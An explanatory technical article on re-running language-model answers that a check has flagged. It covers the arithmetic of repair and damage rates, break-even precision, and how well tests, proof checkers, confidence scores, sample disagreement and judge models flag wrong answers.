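# Retrying flagged model outputs: where a second attempt recovers the right answer and where failures persist

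## What it means to retry a flagged answer

A language model can answer the same prompt correctly on one run and incorrectly on the next. Software built around the model can often test an output before anyone relies on it, by running generated code, comparing a reply with a required format, or computing a score for the model's uncertainty. When the test casts doubt on an answer, the simplest remedy is to run the model on the task again.

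A flag marks an answer as doubtful, and a retry is any further attempt by the same model after a flag. A check can flag a correct answer, and a retry can fail. Whether flagging and retrying helps depends on how often each of these errors happens.

### One pass through the loop

Rykhtik (2026), in *Verification-Gated Redraw and Repair for Local Small Language Models*, ran a very simple version of the loop. Two small models running locally, Ornith 1.5 9B and Gemma 4 E4B, each attempted 72 programming tasks: 40 in Python, 16 database queries in SQL and 16 shell commands. One of the SQL tasks asks for the labels in a queue, sorted by ascending priority, with rows that have no priority listed last. The prompt states the task and includes an example table with the expected output.

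The model's first attempt is a query. The check runs that query on the example table and raises a flag if the result differs from the expected output. SQLite, the database in the experiment, puts missing values first by default, so a query with an ordinary sort gives the wrong order on any table that contains a missing value. After a flag, the program sends the original prompt again, without mentioning the rejected query, and the model writes another. This is a blind resample. In an informed retry, the prompt also includes something new, such as a notice of failure, the failed query or an error message.

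The system also needs a rule for which answer to return. Rykhtik's program returned the first answer that passed the check, or the second if both failed. In *Detection Is Not Enough*, which uses informed retries, Hegde (2026) distinguishes two rules. "Replace" always returns the second answer, while "select" uses a further test to choose between the two. *Fix What's Wrong, Keep What's Right* (2026), which deals with errors in mathematical optimization models written by language models, uses a more cautious rule that keeps the original unless a new candidate passes an audit. The choice of rule matters most when the check flags a right answer by mistake, because "replace" discards that answer and gives the user whatever the second run produced.

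In Rykhtik's experiment, the check rejected 18 of Ornith's 72 first answers and 23 of Gemma's. The blind resample fixed 6 of the 18 and 5 of the 23, which raised Ornith's total from 37 to 43 right answers and Gemma's from 40 to 45. Every rejected answer was wrong, so a retry could not replace a right answer with a wrong one. These are small counts from a single run per task, and neither gain is statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Another 17 first answers from Ornith and 9 from Gemma passed the check but failed Rykhtik's fuller tests afterwards. Retrying could not fix these because the check never flagged them.

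Programmers also use "retry" to mean resending a request to a hosted model after it fails without producing an answer, for example because the connection drops or the server is overloaded. Anthropic's *Claude API errors* lists separate codes for rate limits, timeouts and overload, and the company's client library resends requests after such transient failures, twice by default, with a longer pause before each try. UC San Diego gives similar advice to users of its model service, and warns that a resend can create a second response and a second charge. These resends respond to failed requests rather than poor answers, so a successful one returns a first answer, which has not yet been checked.

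Both kinds of retry can occur in the same system. The pipeline in *Names Can Hurt* (2026) checks code from the model llama-3.1-8b for software packages that do not exist. Of 300 prompts, 114 triggered a retry, and retrying fixed 28 of them. The pipeline sent the other 86 to a different model, but one of those requests failed because of the hosting company's rate limit. That request only needs to be resent after a pause. The 114 are retries in the sense used here, new attempts after a suspect answer.

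### Why the second answer can differ

Before each token, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a sampler picks one. A setting called temperature controls how far the sampler favours the likeliest candidates. If token $i$ has probability $p_i$ at temperature 1, then at temperature $T$ its probability becomes

$$p_i(T) = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}.$$

If three candidate tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, a temperature of 0.5 changes them to roughly 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. As the temperature falls towards zero, all the probability moves to the top candidate, and at zero the sampler always picks it (greedy decoding). Each chosen token becomes part of the input for the next, so a different draw early in an answer can change everything after it, which gives a blind resample a chance to correct the first attempt. Rykhtik requested a temperature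 of 0.6 for both attempts.

Under greedy decoding, a blind resample should reproduce the same text, including any mistake, but hosted models don't always do this. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes a September 2025 experiment in which Qwen3-235B received the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 runs were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 runs placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and 8 in "New York City".

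This happens because servers process many users' requests together in batches. The size of the batch changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers, which changes how the results are rounded. When two candidate tokens have almost equal probability, the rounding can change which one is chosen. With routines that keep the order of addition fixed, all 1,000 texts were identical. The effect can be larger in models that write out long reasoning before they answer. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes how small rounding differences in early tokens grow into different chains of thought and change the accuracy.

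This is a poor substitute for sampling when retrying an answer. If the Feynman answer had been under a hundred tokens long, all of those runs would have returned the same output.

Many developers can no longer choose the temperature. Anthropic returns an error for any non-default temperature on Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, and tells users to leave the setting out for Claude Fable 5.2. OpenAI's gpt-5-mini accepted only the default value of 1, according to an error message that a developer quoted in the forum thread *GPT-5 models*. A blind resample on such a model runs at the provider's default, so the developer cannot raise the temperature to try to get a more different second answer.

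### Counting repairs and damage

Suppose 70 of a model's 100 first answers are right and 30 are wrong, and the check flags 25 of them.

| | First answer right | First answer wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 5 | 20 | 25 |
| Not flagged | 65 | 10 | 75 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

Flag precision is the share of flagged answers that are wrong, here 20 of 25, or 80%. The system runs the model again on all 25 flagged problems and, under the "replace" rule, returns the new answers. Suppose 5 of the 20 wrong answers become right and 2 of the 5 right answers become wrong. The repair rate, $R$, is then 25%, and the damage rate, $D$, is 40%. The 75 unflagged answers stay as they were, including the 10 wrong ones.

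The final count is 70 + 5 − 2 = 73, so 25 extra runs raised accuracy by three percentage points. With the same $R$ and $D$ but a less precise check, the loop could have lowered accuracy. The break-even precision is the precision at which gains and losses cancel.

Some published rates use different denominators. *Fix What's Wrong, Keep What's Right* reports "rescue" as a share of all the answers that began wrong, flagged or not, and "regression" as a share of all those that began right. On the invented batch, rescue would be 5 of 30, about 17%, and regression 2 of 70, about 3%. The 3% regression and the 40% damage rate count the same two spoiled answers. The wider denominators are right for judging a whole system, but they are less useful for deciding what to do about a particular flag, because they mix the performance of the check with that of the retry.

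Coverage is the probability that at least one attempt at a problem is correct, whether or not the system returns it. In the batch, 75 problems had a correct attempt, the original 70 plus the 5 repairs. The system returned correct answers to only 73 because it discarded the other two. Coverage is therefore an upper limit on the system's score, reached only if it always picks a correct attempt when there is one.

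If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, then all $k$ attempts fail with probability $(1-p)^k$, and coverage is

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

If each attempt at a problem independently succeeds with probability $p = 0.27$, the chance of at least one correct answer is 47% after two attempts and 96% after ten. Applying this calculation to a whole set of problems assumes that a failed attempt doesn't suggest a harder problem, which is not true in practice. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct produced at least one correct answer in ten attempts on 61% of a set of mathematics problems, while its average success rate of 27% would predict 96%.

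### Where the practice comes from

Retrying a model until an output passes a check has the same structure as rejection sampling, which statisticians use when a distribution is hard to sample directly. They sample from an easier distribution and keep only the draws that pass a test. Retrying therefore samples from the model's own distribution, restricted to outputs the check accepts.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, attribute the method's appeal to the fact that the loop can in principle continue until a correct answer appears. A proof checker accepts only correct proofs, but unit tests can pass an incorrect program because they run it on a limited set of inputs. Developers also use this technique to collect training data for reasoning models, keeping only the sampled solutions that a verifier accepts.

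The measurements that made repeated sampling a subject of its own came from Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*. There were precedents. AlphaCode, a system for competitive programming, had kept improving with up to a million samples per problem. Brown and colleagues looked for the same pattern across five collections of mathematics and programming problems, with up to 10,000 attempts per problem, each independent of the others and each from the same prompt. To estimate coverage at $k$ attempts they drew a larger number $N$, counted the $C$ correct ones, and computed

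$$1-\binom{N-C}{k}\bigg/\binom{N}{k}.$$

The fraction is the chance that $k$ attempts picked at random from the $N$ would all be wrong.

Coverage rose with the number of attempts on all five collections. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real bug reports from software projects, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% with one attempt per report and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%. On competitive programming problems, coverage for Gemma-2B, a much smaller model, rose from 0.02% with one attempt to 7.1% with 10,000. For most models and tasks, the simple curve $c \approx \exp(ak^b)$ fit coverage $c$ well, where $k$ is the number of attempts and $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants.

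Those models are far behind the ones in use at the end of 2026, so the percentages are now mostly of historical interest, but the gap between finding a right answer and returning it is a more lasting result. On the MATH collection, coverage for Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose from 82.9% at 100 attempts to 98.44% at 10,000. Over the same range, the usual ways of picking one answer without an outside check (a majority vote or a second model that scores the candidates) gained at most about one point, from 40.50% to 41.41%.

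Brown and colleagues drew all their samples whether or not an early one was right, while a retry loop stops at the first answer that passes the check. If the check never errs, both methods reach the same success rate for the same maximum number of attempts $k$, but the loop needs $(1-(1-p)^k)/p$ attempts on average. For $p = 0.27$ and a limit of ten, that is about 3.5 attempts instead of ten.

People say retrying takes little computation largely because only flagged cases are run again. It also needs no training or access to the model's weights, so it works on any model a developer can prompt. Rykhtik found that allowing one blind resample raised the average output per task from 141 to 168 tokens (19%) for Ornith and from 307 to 418 (36%) for Gemma. Running every task twice would have roughly doubled both averages.

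Price comparisons with stronger models can make retrying look better than it is, though. Brown and colleagues report that five attempts per bug report with the DeepSeek model solved 29.62% of SWE-bench Lite for $10.80, while one attempt with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.70% for $51. The benchmark's tests decided which of the five attempts counted, but a developer with a new bug report seldom has tests written for the fix. A low price per retry also doesn't mean a low price per corrected answer. In Rykhtik's experiment, Gemma's 23 retries produced five more right answers, or one for every four to five retries.

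## Signals that mark an answer as suspect

### How to measure a check

In the invented batch of 100 answers, the check had a precision of 80%. It flagged 20 of the 30 wrong answers, a recall of 67%, and 5 of the 70 right answers, a false-alarm rate of 7%.

Unit tests return a pass or a fail, but many other checks return a score, and the developer chooses the threshold at which a score becomes a flag. Researchers use AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to compare scores without fixing a threshold. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (Del, Kängsepp et al., 2026) defines AUROC as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random scores have an AUROC of 0.5, and a score that ranks every right answer above every wrong one has an AUROC of 1.

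A high AUROC doesn't guarantee that retrying will help. AUROC doesn't depend on the share of wrong answers, but precision does. Suppose the check from the invented batch, with the same recall and false-alarm rate, runs on a better model that gets 950 of 1,000 answers right. It flags about 33 of the 50 wrong answers and 68 of the 950 right ones, so its precision falls from 80% to 33%. Precision also depends on the threshold. A detector that Hegde built for mathematics answers had a precision of 97.3% on training questions when it flagged the most suspicious 10% of answers, and 82.1% when it flagged 70%. The precision required for retrying to help depends on the retry's repair and damage rates, which AUROC doesn't measure.

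In *How Language Models Fail*, Thoria, Jafari and colleagues (2026) chose the area under the precision-recall curve (PR-AUC) because they worked with failure rates from 5% to 84%. The chance level of PR-AUC equals the failure rate, so a score of 0.42 is barely above chance on a task where 40% of answers are wrong, but well above it on one where 5% are.

The main families of check differ in what they read, what they cost and which errors get past them.

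| Signal | What it reads | What it returns | Extra cost | Errors it cannot detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execution and unit tests | A program's behaviour on chosen inputs | Pass or fail, often with the failing case | Running the code, and writing the tests | Faults in behaviour that no test covers |
| Proof checker | A formal statement and its proof | Accepted, or an error | Translating the claim and writing the proof | A formal statement that differs from the intended one |
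| Schema rules | Format, types and required fields | Valid, or a list of violations | Almost none | Wrong content in the right format |
| Token probabilities | The model's probabilities at each token | A score | Almost none, if the provider exposes them | Errors to which the model gives high probability |
| Disagreement among samples | Final answers from several runs | A score | A full run for each extra sample | The same error in every sample |
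| Reasoning trace | The equations in the trace, or the order and repetition of its steps | A score | Parsing, and labelled traces for calibration | A wrong plan carried out cleanly |
| Judge model | The question and the answer | A verdict or a score | Another model call | Errors that the judge would also make |

### Tests, proofs and format rules

A failed unit test is usually a precise flag, because the program has produced a wrong result on a known input. A pass is weaker evidence of correctness, because the tests may never run the code that a patch changed, or may run it without checking the property that matters (*SWE-ABS*, 2026). The *SWE-ABS* method adds tests for the changed code, then generates plausible wrong patches that pass the existing tests and writes further tests to reject them. These stronger tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had previously passed, according to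 *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026).

The gap is also large for a 2026 model. In *SWE-Proof*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 the 500 real software issues in SWE-bench Verified, and its patches passed the hidden tests on 85.0% of them. Auditor models then looked for new tests that the human-written fix passes and Claude's patch fails. Patches for only 58.2% of the issues survived, so the audit overturned nearly a third of the patches that had passed. Some of the overturned patches may be acceptable alternatives, since the audit treats the human fix as the standard.

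Tests can be much better than this when they are designed to defeat wrong solutions, as in programming contests. For *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026), annotators reviewed 216 repaired contest programs that passed the tests but differed from the reference solution, and rejected only 4 (1.85%). The paper also cites a false-acceptance rate of 6.5% in a sample of 101 programs written for contest problems.

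A developer with a new bug report often has no tests for it, and can ask a model to write some. *SWEPatchTest* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how well such tests separate correct patches from wrong ones, using 619 tasks and 82,579 patches produced by coding agents. Tests by GPT-5.6-sol rejected 88.57% of wrong patches but accepted only 50.20% of correct ones. Tests by Claude Opus 4.8 were more balanced, rejecting 74.12% of wrong patches and accepting 76.47% of correct ones. For one issue in the web server Caddy, GPT-5.6-sol's test rejected a correct patch because the test required an error message for an empty setting, which the issue never asked for. The same test accepted a wrong patch because it didn't check the order of network addresses, which the official tests do check.

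Stricter tests don't always flag wrong answers more accurately. *SWE-ABS* inspected its own new tests before the main evaluation and found that 53 of 500 tasks had tests tied to details of the reference patch. A loop using such tests would retry correct answers until one happened to resemble the reference.

Proof checkers remove the problem of untested inputs because an accepted proof establishes the formal statement for every case it covers. In Lean, a programming language for writing proofs, a small trusted program called the kernel checks every step, and other software can check an exported proof independently (de Moura, 2026, *Lean*). The remaining risk is that the formal statement differs from the claim the user cares about.

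*The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) describes two plausible but flawed Lean versions of the theorem that every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. One omits the condition that the set is non-empty. The other swaps the order of "there exists" and "for all". In the original theorem, a single point has a value at least as high as every other point's. The swapped version requires only that for each point, some point has a value at least as high, which is trivially true because every point matches its own value. Current translation systems accept both versions. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) records cruder cases, including an empty file, which compiles without errors, and a file that defines a key concept as "true".

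Translation errors especially weaken a flag because they are more common on wrong answers. In tests of *LeanSide* (2026), a system that translates students' proof steps into Lean, experts judged that the translation misrepresented 18 of 1,038 correct steps (2%) and 22 of 117 incorrect ones (19%). In 12 cases the student had made a small slip, such as multiplying matrices of incompatible sizes. The faulty step didn't compile in Lean, so the translation loop corrected it, and the checker received a version without the student's mistake.

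Software specifications have a similar weakness. Ma and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.8 to write formal specifications from issue descriptions, and auditors passed only 56% of them. The most common fault, in 42.5% of cases, was leaving out part of the required behaviour. Letting the model verify its patches against its own specifications didn't raise its score on the hidden tests. Giving it a correct specification instead raised the score from 85.0% to about 95%, although part of that gain came from the specification also indicating which code to change.

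Schema checks need the least computation. A program can confirm in well under a second that a reply is valid JSON (a standard data format), has the required fields and uses the right types. If the prompt asks for three colours as a JSON array, a rule that counts the items will flag a reply with four colours, but not one with three animals.

### Token probabilities

A system can also score an answer from the model's token probabilities, without running the model again. One common score is entropy, $-\sum_i p_i \log p_i$, which is high when the probability is spread over many tokens. Another is the margin, the difference in probability between the two most likely tokens. For three candidates with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.90 (with natural logarithms) and the margin is 0.30. For probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, the entropy is 0.11 and the margin is 0.97.

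On short factual questions, a token-level confidence score from a single run can work as well as methods that use many times more compute. *The First Token Knows* (2026) compares such a score with agreement among ten extra samples, on three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. On one set of questions, the single-run score had an average AUROC of 0.875, against 0.839 for agreement. On another, the averages were 0.764 and 0.748.

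A reasoning trace may run to thousands of tokens, so Thoria and colleagues tested how much of it is needed to predict whether the final answer is wrong. They ran nine models, from Qwen3.5-2B to Gemini 2.5 Pro, on mathematics, science and programming questions. At each token they computed entropy, margin and three related quantities, then took the average and maximum of each over the first 128 tokens, the first 256, and so on up to 2,048. They used logistic regression to predict wrong answers from these ten numbers and compared each early window with the whole trace.

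In 14 of 23 combinations of model and question set, a window early in the trace predicted failure better than the whole trace did. Thoria and colleagues call this committed failure. They interpret it as the model settling on a wrong approach early, after which later tokens only dilute the signal. The clearest case is Gemma4-31B on programming problems. In the other nine combinations, prediction generally improved as the window grew, with no clear early peak. They call this persistent uncertainty, and Llama3.1-8B on competition mathematics is a typical example.

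The early advantage is small, with a pooled estimate of 0.013 PR-AUC (95% confidence interval 0.005 to 0.020), and the individual intervals include zero in most of the 14 combinations. The method is also biased towards finding an advantage, because it counts a combination as committed when its best early window beats the whole trace, and the best of several windows will sometimes do so by chance. The result is a good reason to test early windows on one's own model, but it doesn't yet justify discarding the rest of the trace.

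Access to token probabilities is another limit. When Thoria and colleagues ran their tests, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro exposed probabilities for only the 20 most likely tokens at each position, and Claude models exposed none.

### Disagreement among samples

A system without access to probabilities can run the same prompt several times and compare the answers. In *When Models Hesitate*, Arana, Carandang and colleagues (2026) drew five samples per prompt at a temperature of 0.7, took the majority answer, and computed the entropy of the five answers. Five identical answers have an entropy of 0, a 4–1 split about 0.50, and a 3–2 split about 0.67. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 on 130 prompts each.

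All five samples agreed in 421 of the 520 cases, and 40 of those answers (9.5%) were wrong. The samples disagreed in the other 99 cases, and 61 of the majority answers (61.6%) were wrong. Flagging every case with any disagreement gives a precision of 61.6%, a recall of 60% (61 of 101 errors), and a false-alarm rate of 9%. No disagreement threshold can catch the 40 errors that were repeated in all five samples.

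AUROC was 0.680 on mathematics word problems, 0.656 on multiple-choice questions and 0.963 on prompts with a formatting constraint. The last figure is less useful than it looks because, for those prompts, the program recorded only whether each reply satisfied the constraint. A developer who can run that program can flag bad replies directly, without the entropy.

Free-form answers are harder to compare because two sentences can be worded differently but mean the same thing. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) finds that comparing answers in pairs with a natural language inference model ranks errors better than comparing them as points in a semantic space.

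On difficult reasoning questions, disagreement among repeated samples predicted failure much better than token probabilities did. Thoria and colleagues drew 15 samples from each of three models on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. Sample disagreement had a PR-AUC of about 0.78, against 0.42 for token-level uncertainty from a single run. Combining the two raised the figure by 0.026 to 0.045, but with so few questions, the gain for each model could be due to chance.

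Asking the model how confident it is takes less compute than drawing fifteen samples of long reasoning. *Probability is Not Enough* (2026) notes that when the model writes its answer and its confidence together, it can focus on the answer it already favors. One remedy is to have it divide a total probability of 1 among several candidate answers.

Del and colleagues compared stated confidence with agreement across runs in three open reasoning models, gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-R1-8B. On mathematics, stated confidence from one run had an average AUROC of 0.713. With eight runs, stated confidence averaged over the runs that gave the majority answer reached 0.814, and agreement reached 0.794. A plain average of the two signals reached 0.842 with only two runs. With two runs, this combination also scored 0.802 on other sciences and 0.749 on the humanities, higher than either signal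 alone with eight runs. Asking for a confidence score as well looks worthwhile for a developer who can run one extra sample.

### The reasoning trace as evidence

Some detectors are based on the text a model writes instead of its probabilities. In *The Tell-Tale Trace*, Sourav and Balwani (2026) had models work out whether any assignment of true and false values could satisfy every clause of a logical formula. A program labelled each sentence of the reasoning as planning, assigning values, verifying, backtracking or finalising, then measured how often the trace repeated itself and how varied its transitions between these steps were. Each model's own correct traces were used to set the thresholds for flagging. On new puzzles, the score from these measurements flagged 80.2% of Llama3-8B's wrong traces before the model gave its answer, 78.2% of OLMo2-13B's, and 35.7% of Llama3-70B's.

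Such early flags could save the compute needed to finish an attempt that will fail. However, Sourav and Balwani don't report how many right traces the same thresholds flag, so the precision is unknown. The signs of failure also differ between models. Wrong traces from OLMo2-13B were less repetitive than its right ones but more repetitive than right traces from Qwen3-14B. Backtracking was more frequent in wrong traces, and this was the only sizeable difference that held within all three models Sourav and Balwani compared this way.

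Hegde's detector reads the content of the trace instead. It was designed for LLaMA-2-7B-chat, an old and weak model, on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems in words. The detector extracts every equation from the model's working and measures four things:

- the share of equations that are true, according to a computer algebra system;
- the overlap between the numbers in the question and those in the working;
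- whether the working ever computes the quantity that the question asks for;
- whether each step uses only given numbers or earlier results.

Two classifiers combine these measurements with word frequencies to estimate the probability that an answer is wrong. On 1,319 test questions, the AUROC was 0.741. At the chosen threshold, the detector flagged 540 answers, of which 473 were wrong (87.6% precision and about 50% recall). Flagging answers at random would have given 72% precision, because the model got 72% of all the questions wrong.

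The AUROC stalled there because 67.1% of the wrong traces contain no false equation. In one question, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day, and she eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest at $2 each. The right answer is $18. The model wrote 16 × 3 = 48, 48 − 3 = 45, 45 − 4 = 41 and 2 × 41 = 82. Each equation is true, each number comes from the question or an earlier step, and the result is an amount of money, as the question requires. The only mistake is multiplying the eggs laid by the eggs eaten. The detector gave this answer a 0.581 probability of being wrong, below its 0.683 threshold for flagging. It flagged only 12% of traces with a wrong plan and correct arithmetic, compared with 18.3% of right traces.

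### Changing one number in the question

Hegde looks for errors of this kind by testing whether the method in the trace predicts the model's answer to a slightly different question. Hegde applies this test to the egg problem.

1. The program turns the working into a formula by replacing each number with its source. Here the formula is price × (eggs laid × eggs eaten − eggs eaten − eggs baked).
2. It changes one number in the question, for instance the price from $2 to $5.
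3. It evaluates the formula with the new number, which gives 5 × 41 = 205.
4. It puts the changed question to the same model and compares the two results. A match supports the trace and a mismatch refutes it.

The model answered 450, so the probe refuted the trace. Changing the number of eggs from 16 to 32 also produced a mismatch, since the formula gave 178 and the model answered 72. The true answers to the changed questions are 45 and 50, so the model got both wrong. Its unreliability and the faulty plan therefore both contributed to the refutations. The probe never uses the true answers, so it can run on questions whose answers nobody knows.

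The program changes a number only if it appears once in the question and at least one candidate solution uses it. The new value must also leave a sensible problem, differ from the other numbers and change a prediction. These conditions ruled out 29% of the test questions. On the 847 remaining questions with a usable first answer, the probe refuted 484 of 579 wrong traces (83.6%) and 122 of 268 right ones (45.5%).

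Refutation is a poor flag because the model got only 28.6% of the changed questions right. A right trace usually predicts the correct answer to the changed question, so mismatches were common even when the original working was sound. Of the 606 refuted traces, 80% were wrong, compared with 68% of all 847. Support is more informative because 60.6% of the supported traces were right, against 31.6% overall. Hegde therefore uses support as a reason to prefer an answer, but doesn't use refutation to trigger retries.

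The probe still adds something to the static detector. It refuted 81.4% of traces that had misread the question or followed a wrong plan, errors that leave the arithmetic intact. In an exploratory analysis, averaging the two scores raised AUROC on the 847 questions from 0.740 to 0.773, with about one extra run per question. But if the model applies the same wrong method to both questions, the formula matches and the probe supports a wrong answer, as it did for 95 traces. Hegde didn't test a stronger model, which would probably cause fewer false refutations but might also make its remaining errors more consistently.

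### Judge models and quiet errors

A second model can judge an answer even when there is no test to run or equation to check, as may be the case for an essay or a summary. This check applies most widely, but the judge may pass errors that it would make itself, and its accuracy needs measuring on each task. Some systems require evidence that a program can confirm. The auditors in Ma and colleagues' study had to produce a test that the patch fails, and *FaithSieve* (2026) uses Lean to turn part of a judge's verdict on a mathematical proof into a checkable result.

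Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, used a judge to label whether AI agents had noticed faults in their tools, and compared its labels with a human's. The two agreed on 85.9% of 92 cases when they labeled only whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. Agreement was much weaker with three categories, and Kraishan kept only the two-way labels.

The experiment tested six models, two each from the Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen families, on 24 tasks such as booking travel and managing files. In each faulty run, the software around the agent introduced one fault. In a loud fault, the tool returned an error message because of a timeout, a missing tool or a renamed parameter. In a quiet fault, it returned a value of the usual type and shape but with the wrong content, such as a number shifted by 20 to 60 percent or a list with one item missing.

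Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of runs with a loud fault, which produced an error message, and 58.8% of runs with a quiet fault, which returned a corrupted value. They reported problems in 26.8% of cases where the tool worked properly, so the 58.8% overstates how often they recognised the corrupted value. The three loud faults had almost identical rates, although each called for a different response. This suggests that agents reacted more to the error message than to the type of fault.

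The reasoning model in each pair noticed faults less often than its standard counterpart, by 9.3 percentage points on average. When Kraishan instructed two Claude models to check every tool result, their detection of quiet faults barely changed, from 60.6% to 59.6%. The corrupted values seldom changed what the agents did to files or bookings, but an agent that accepts a wrong value can pass it on to the user as fact.

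These results support checking each value outside the model, as it enters the model's context. A schema rule would accept most of the corrupted values because they have the right type and shape. A rule that compares values with each other can catch some of them, such as a fuel reading above the tank's capacity.

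## When a flag is worth a retry

### The break-even precision

Suppose a check flags $N$ answers with precision $\pi$, and the system replaces each flagged answer with the result of one retry. With a repair rate of $R$ and a damage rate of $D$, the retries repair $\pi NR$ wrong answers and damage $(1-\pi)ND$ right ones, so the number of right answers changes by

$$\Delta = N\bigl(\pi R-(1-\pi)D\bigr).$$

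The change is positive if $\pi R > (1-\pi)D$, which rearranges to

$$\pi > \frac{D}{R+D}.$$

The fraction on the right is the break-even precision. In the invented batch of 100 answers, $R$ was 25% and $D$ was 40%, so the break-even precision was 62%, well below the check's 80%. On the more accurate model, the same check had a precision of only 33%. With the same $R$ and $D$, retrying its 101 flagged answers would repair about 8 and damage about 27.

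If a retry is as likely to break a right answer as to fix a wrong one, more than half of the flagged answers must be wrong for retrying to help. If a retry never breaks a right answer, it helps as long as some flagged answers are wrong.

The formula gives a damaged answer the same weight as a repaired one and treats retries as free. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, gives a more general version, with a weight $\lambda$ on each damaged answer and a price on the extra computation. For a fixed price $c$ per retry, measured in repaired answers, the break-even precision becomes

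$$\frac{\lambda D + c}{R+\lambda D}.$$

### A detector just above the threshold

Hegde's detector for LLaMA-2-7B-chat flagged 540 test answers, 473 wrong and 67 right. The retries were informed: a classifier guessed how the first attempt had failed, and the program used that diagnosis to choose worked examples for the second prompt. The second attempts repaired 58 of the wrong answers and damaged 50 of the right ones. That gives

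$$R=\frac{58}{473}=12.3\%,\qquad D=\frac{50}{67}=74.6\%,\qquad \frac{D}{R+D}=85.9\%.$$

The detector's precision was 87.6%, only 1.7 points above break-even, so 540 retries produced a net gain of 8 right answers. Accuracy rose from 27.8% to 28.4%, a difference that could easily be due to chance ($p = 0.50$). If making a right answer wrong counted twice as much as correcting a wrong one, the break-even precision would be 92.4%, and the same retries would do more harm than good.

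The damage rate is probably so high because the model gets only 28% of all questions right. Many of its right answers, especially the suspicious-looking ones, may be ones it would rarely reach again.

Hegde chose the flagging threshold on training questions, where $R$ was 16.1% and $D$ was 76.5%, which gives a break-even precision of 82.6%. The table shows the expected net change as the detector flags more of the 1,500 first answers. The fourth column is the precision of only the flags added since the previous row, calculated from the second and third columns.

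| Share flagged | Flags | Precision | Precision of the added flags | Expected net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 150 | 97.3% | 97% | +20.4 |
| 20% | 300 | 95.7% | 94% | +36.3 |
| 40% | 600 | 90.7% | 86% | +44.7 |
| 50% | 750 | 88.0% | 77% | +37.4 |
| 70% | 1,050 | 82.1% | 67% | −5.0 |
| 100% | 1,500 | 71.2% | 46% | −158.5 |

At 50%, the overall precision of 88.0% is still above break-even, but the last 150 flags are only 77% precise and lower the total. The best threshold is therefore the point where the precision of the next flags, rather than of all flags together, falls below break-even.

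### Better detection or better repair

Hegde also used the formula to estimate how many right answers the loop would gain on the test questions if parts of it were improved. With the same 540 retries, a perfect detector would gain about 66 right answers instead of 8. Doubling the repair rate with the existing detector would also gain about 66. Eliminating the damage would gain 58, and a repair rate of 50% would gain 187.

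An extra percentage point of either precision or repair rate is worth roughly 4.7 answers. But precision can rise by only 12.4 more points, while the repair rate can rise by almost 88. Hegde therefore concludes that repair is the main problem for this model.

The estimates assume that $R$ and $D$ stay the same when the detector changes. A better detector would flag more answers with a wrong plan and correct arithmetic, and retries might repair those at a different rate. Hegde acknowledges this and treats the figures as rough.

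Hegde suggests that the repair rate is low because most failed attempts leave little to build on. Only 32.9% of the failed training traces contain a false equation that the program could locate, and in 51.6% of those the first false equation is also the first step. So about 16% of the failed traces, $0.329 \times (1-0.516)$, have a correct start before the first error. In the rest, Hegde argues, a repair amounts to a new attempt at a question the model has just failed.

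The 16% is meant as an upper limit, but it may be too low because the calculation treats every trace without a false equation as having nothing worth keeping. Such a trace can still begin with two sensible steps before the model chooses the wrong operation. The argument also holds only if the model's errors are usually this deep. A stronger model that makes more isolated slips could have a much higher repair rate.

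Repair can also be easy if the flag supplies the missing information. Polat, Kurban and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning*, checked models' claims about molecular formulas, crystal structures and formation energies against databases. When a claim failed, the program gave the model the database value and prompted it again. This repaired 80% to 97% of the flagged errors, depending on the kind of claim. The share of errors that the check caught varied much more, from 19% to 94%, so detection limited the results more than repair did. The error rate for molecular formulas fell from 22% to 4% across four models, although nearly all of that gain came from DeepSeek v4 Pro and Qwen3-235B. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 made few such errors to begin with.

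Polat and colleagues then added a second check for formation energies. It flagged an answer when repeated samples disagreed, but it supplied no reference value. The share of errors caught rose from 19% to about 94%, yet accuracy did not improve. For Claude Sonnet 5, only 28% of the flags were correct, and 46% of the regenerated answers were right. The model often lacked the correct value, so retrying produced another wrong answer.

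### Why retrying only known failures hides damage

With a perfect detector, $\pi$ is 1 and the formula reduces to $\Delta = NR$. The same happens in an experiment that retries only answers the researchers already know to be wrong. Because the experiment never retries a right answer, it cannot measure $D$, and its result cannot be negative however much retrying would harm right answers.

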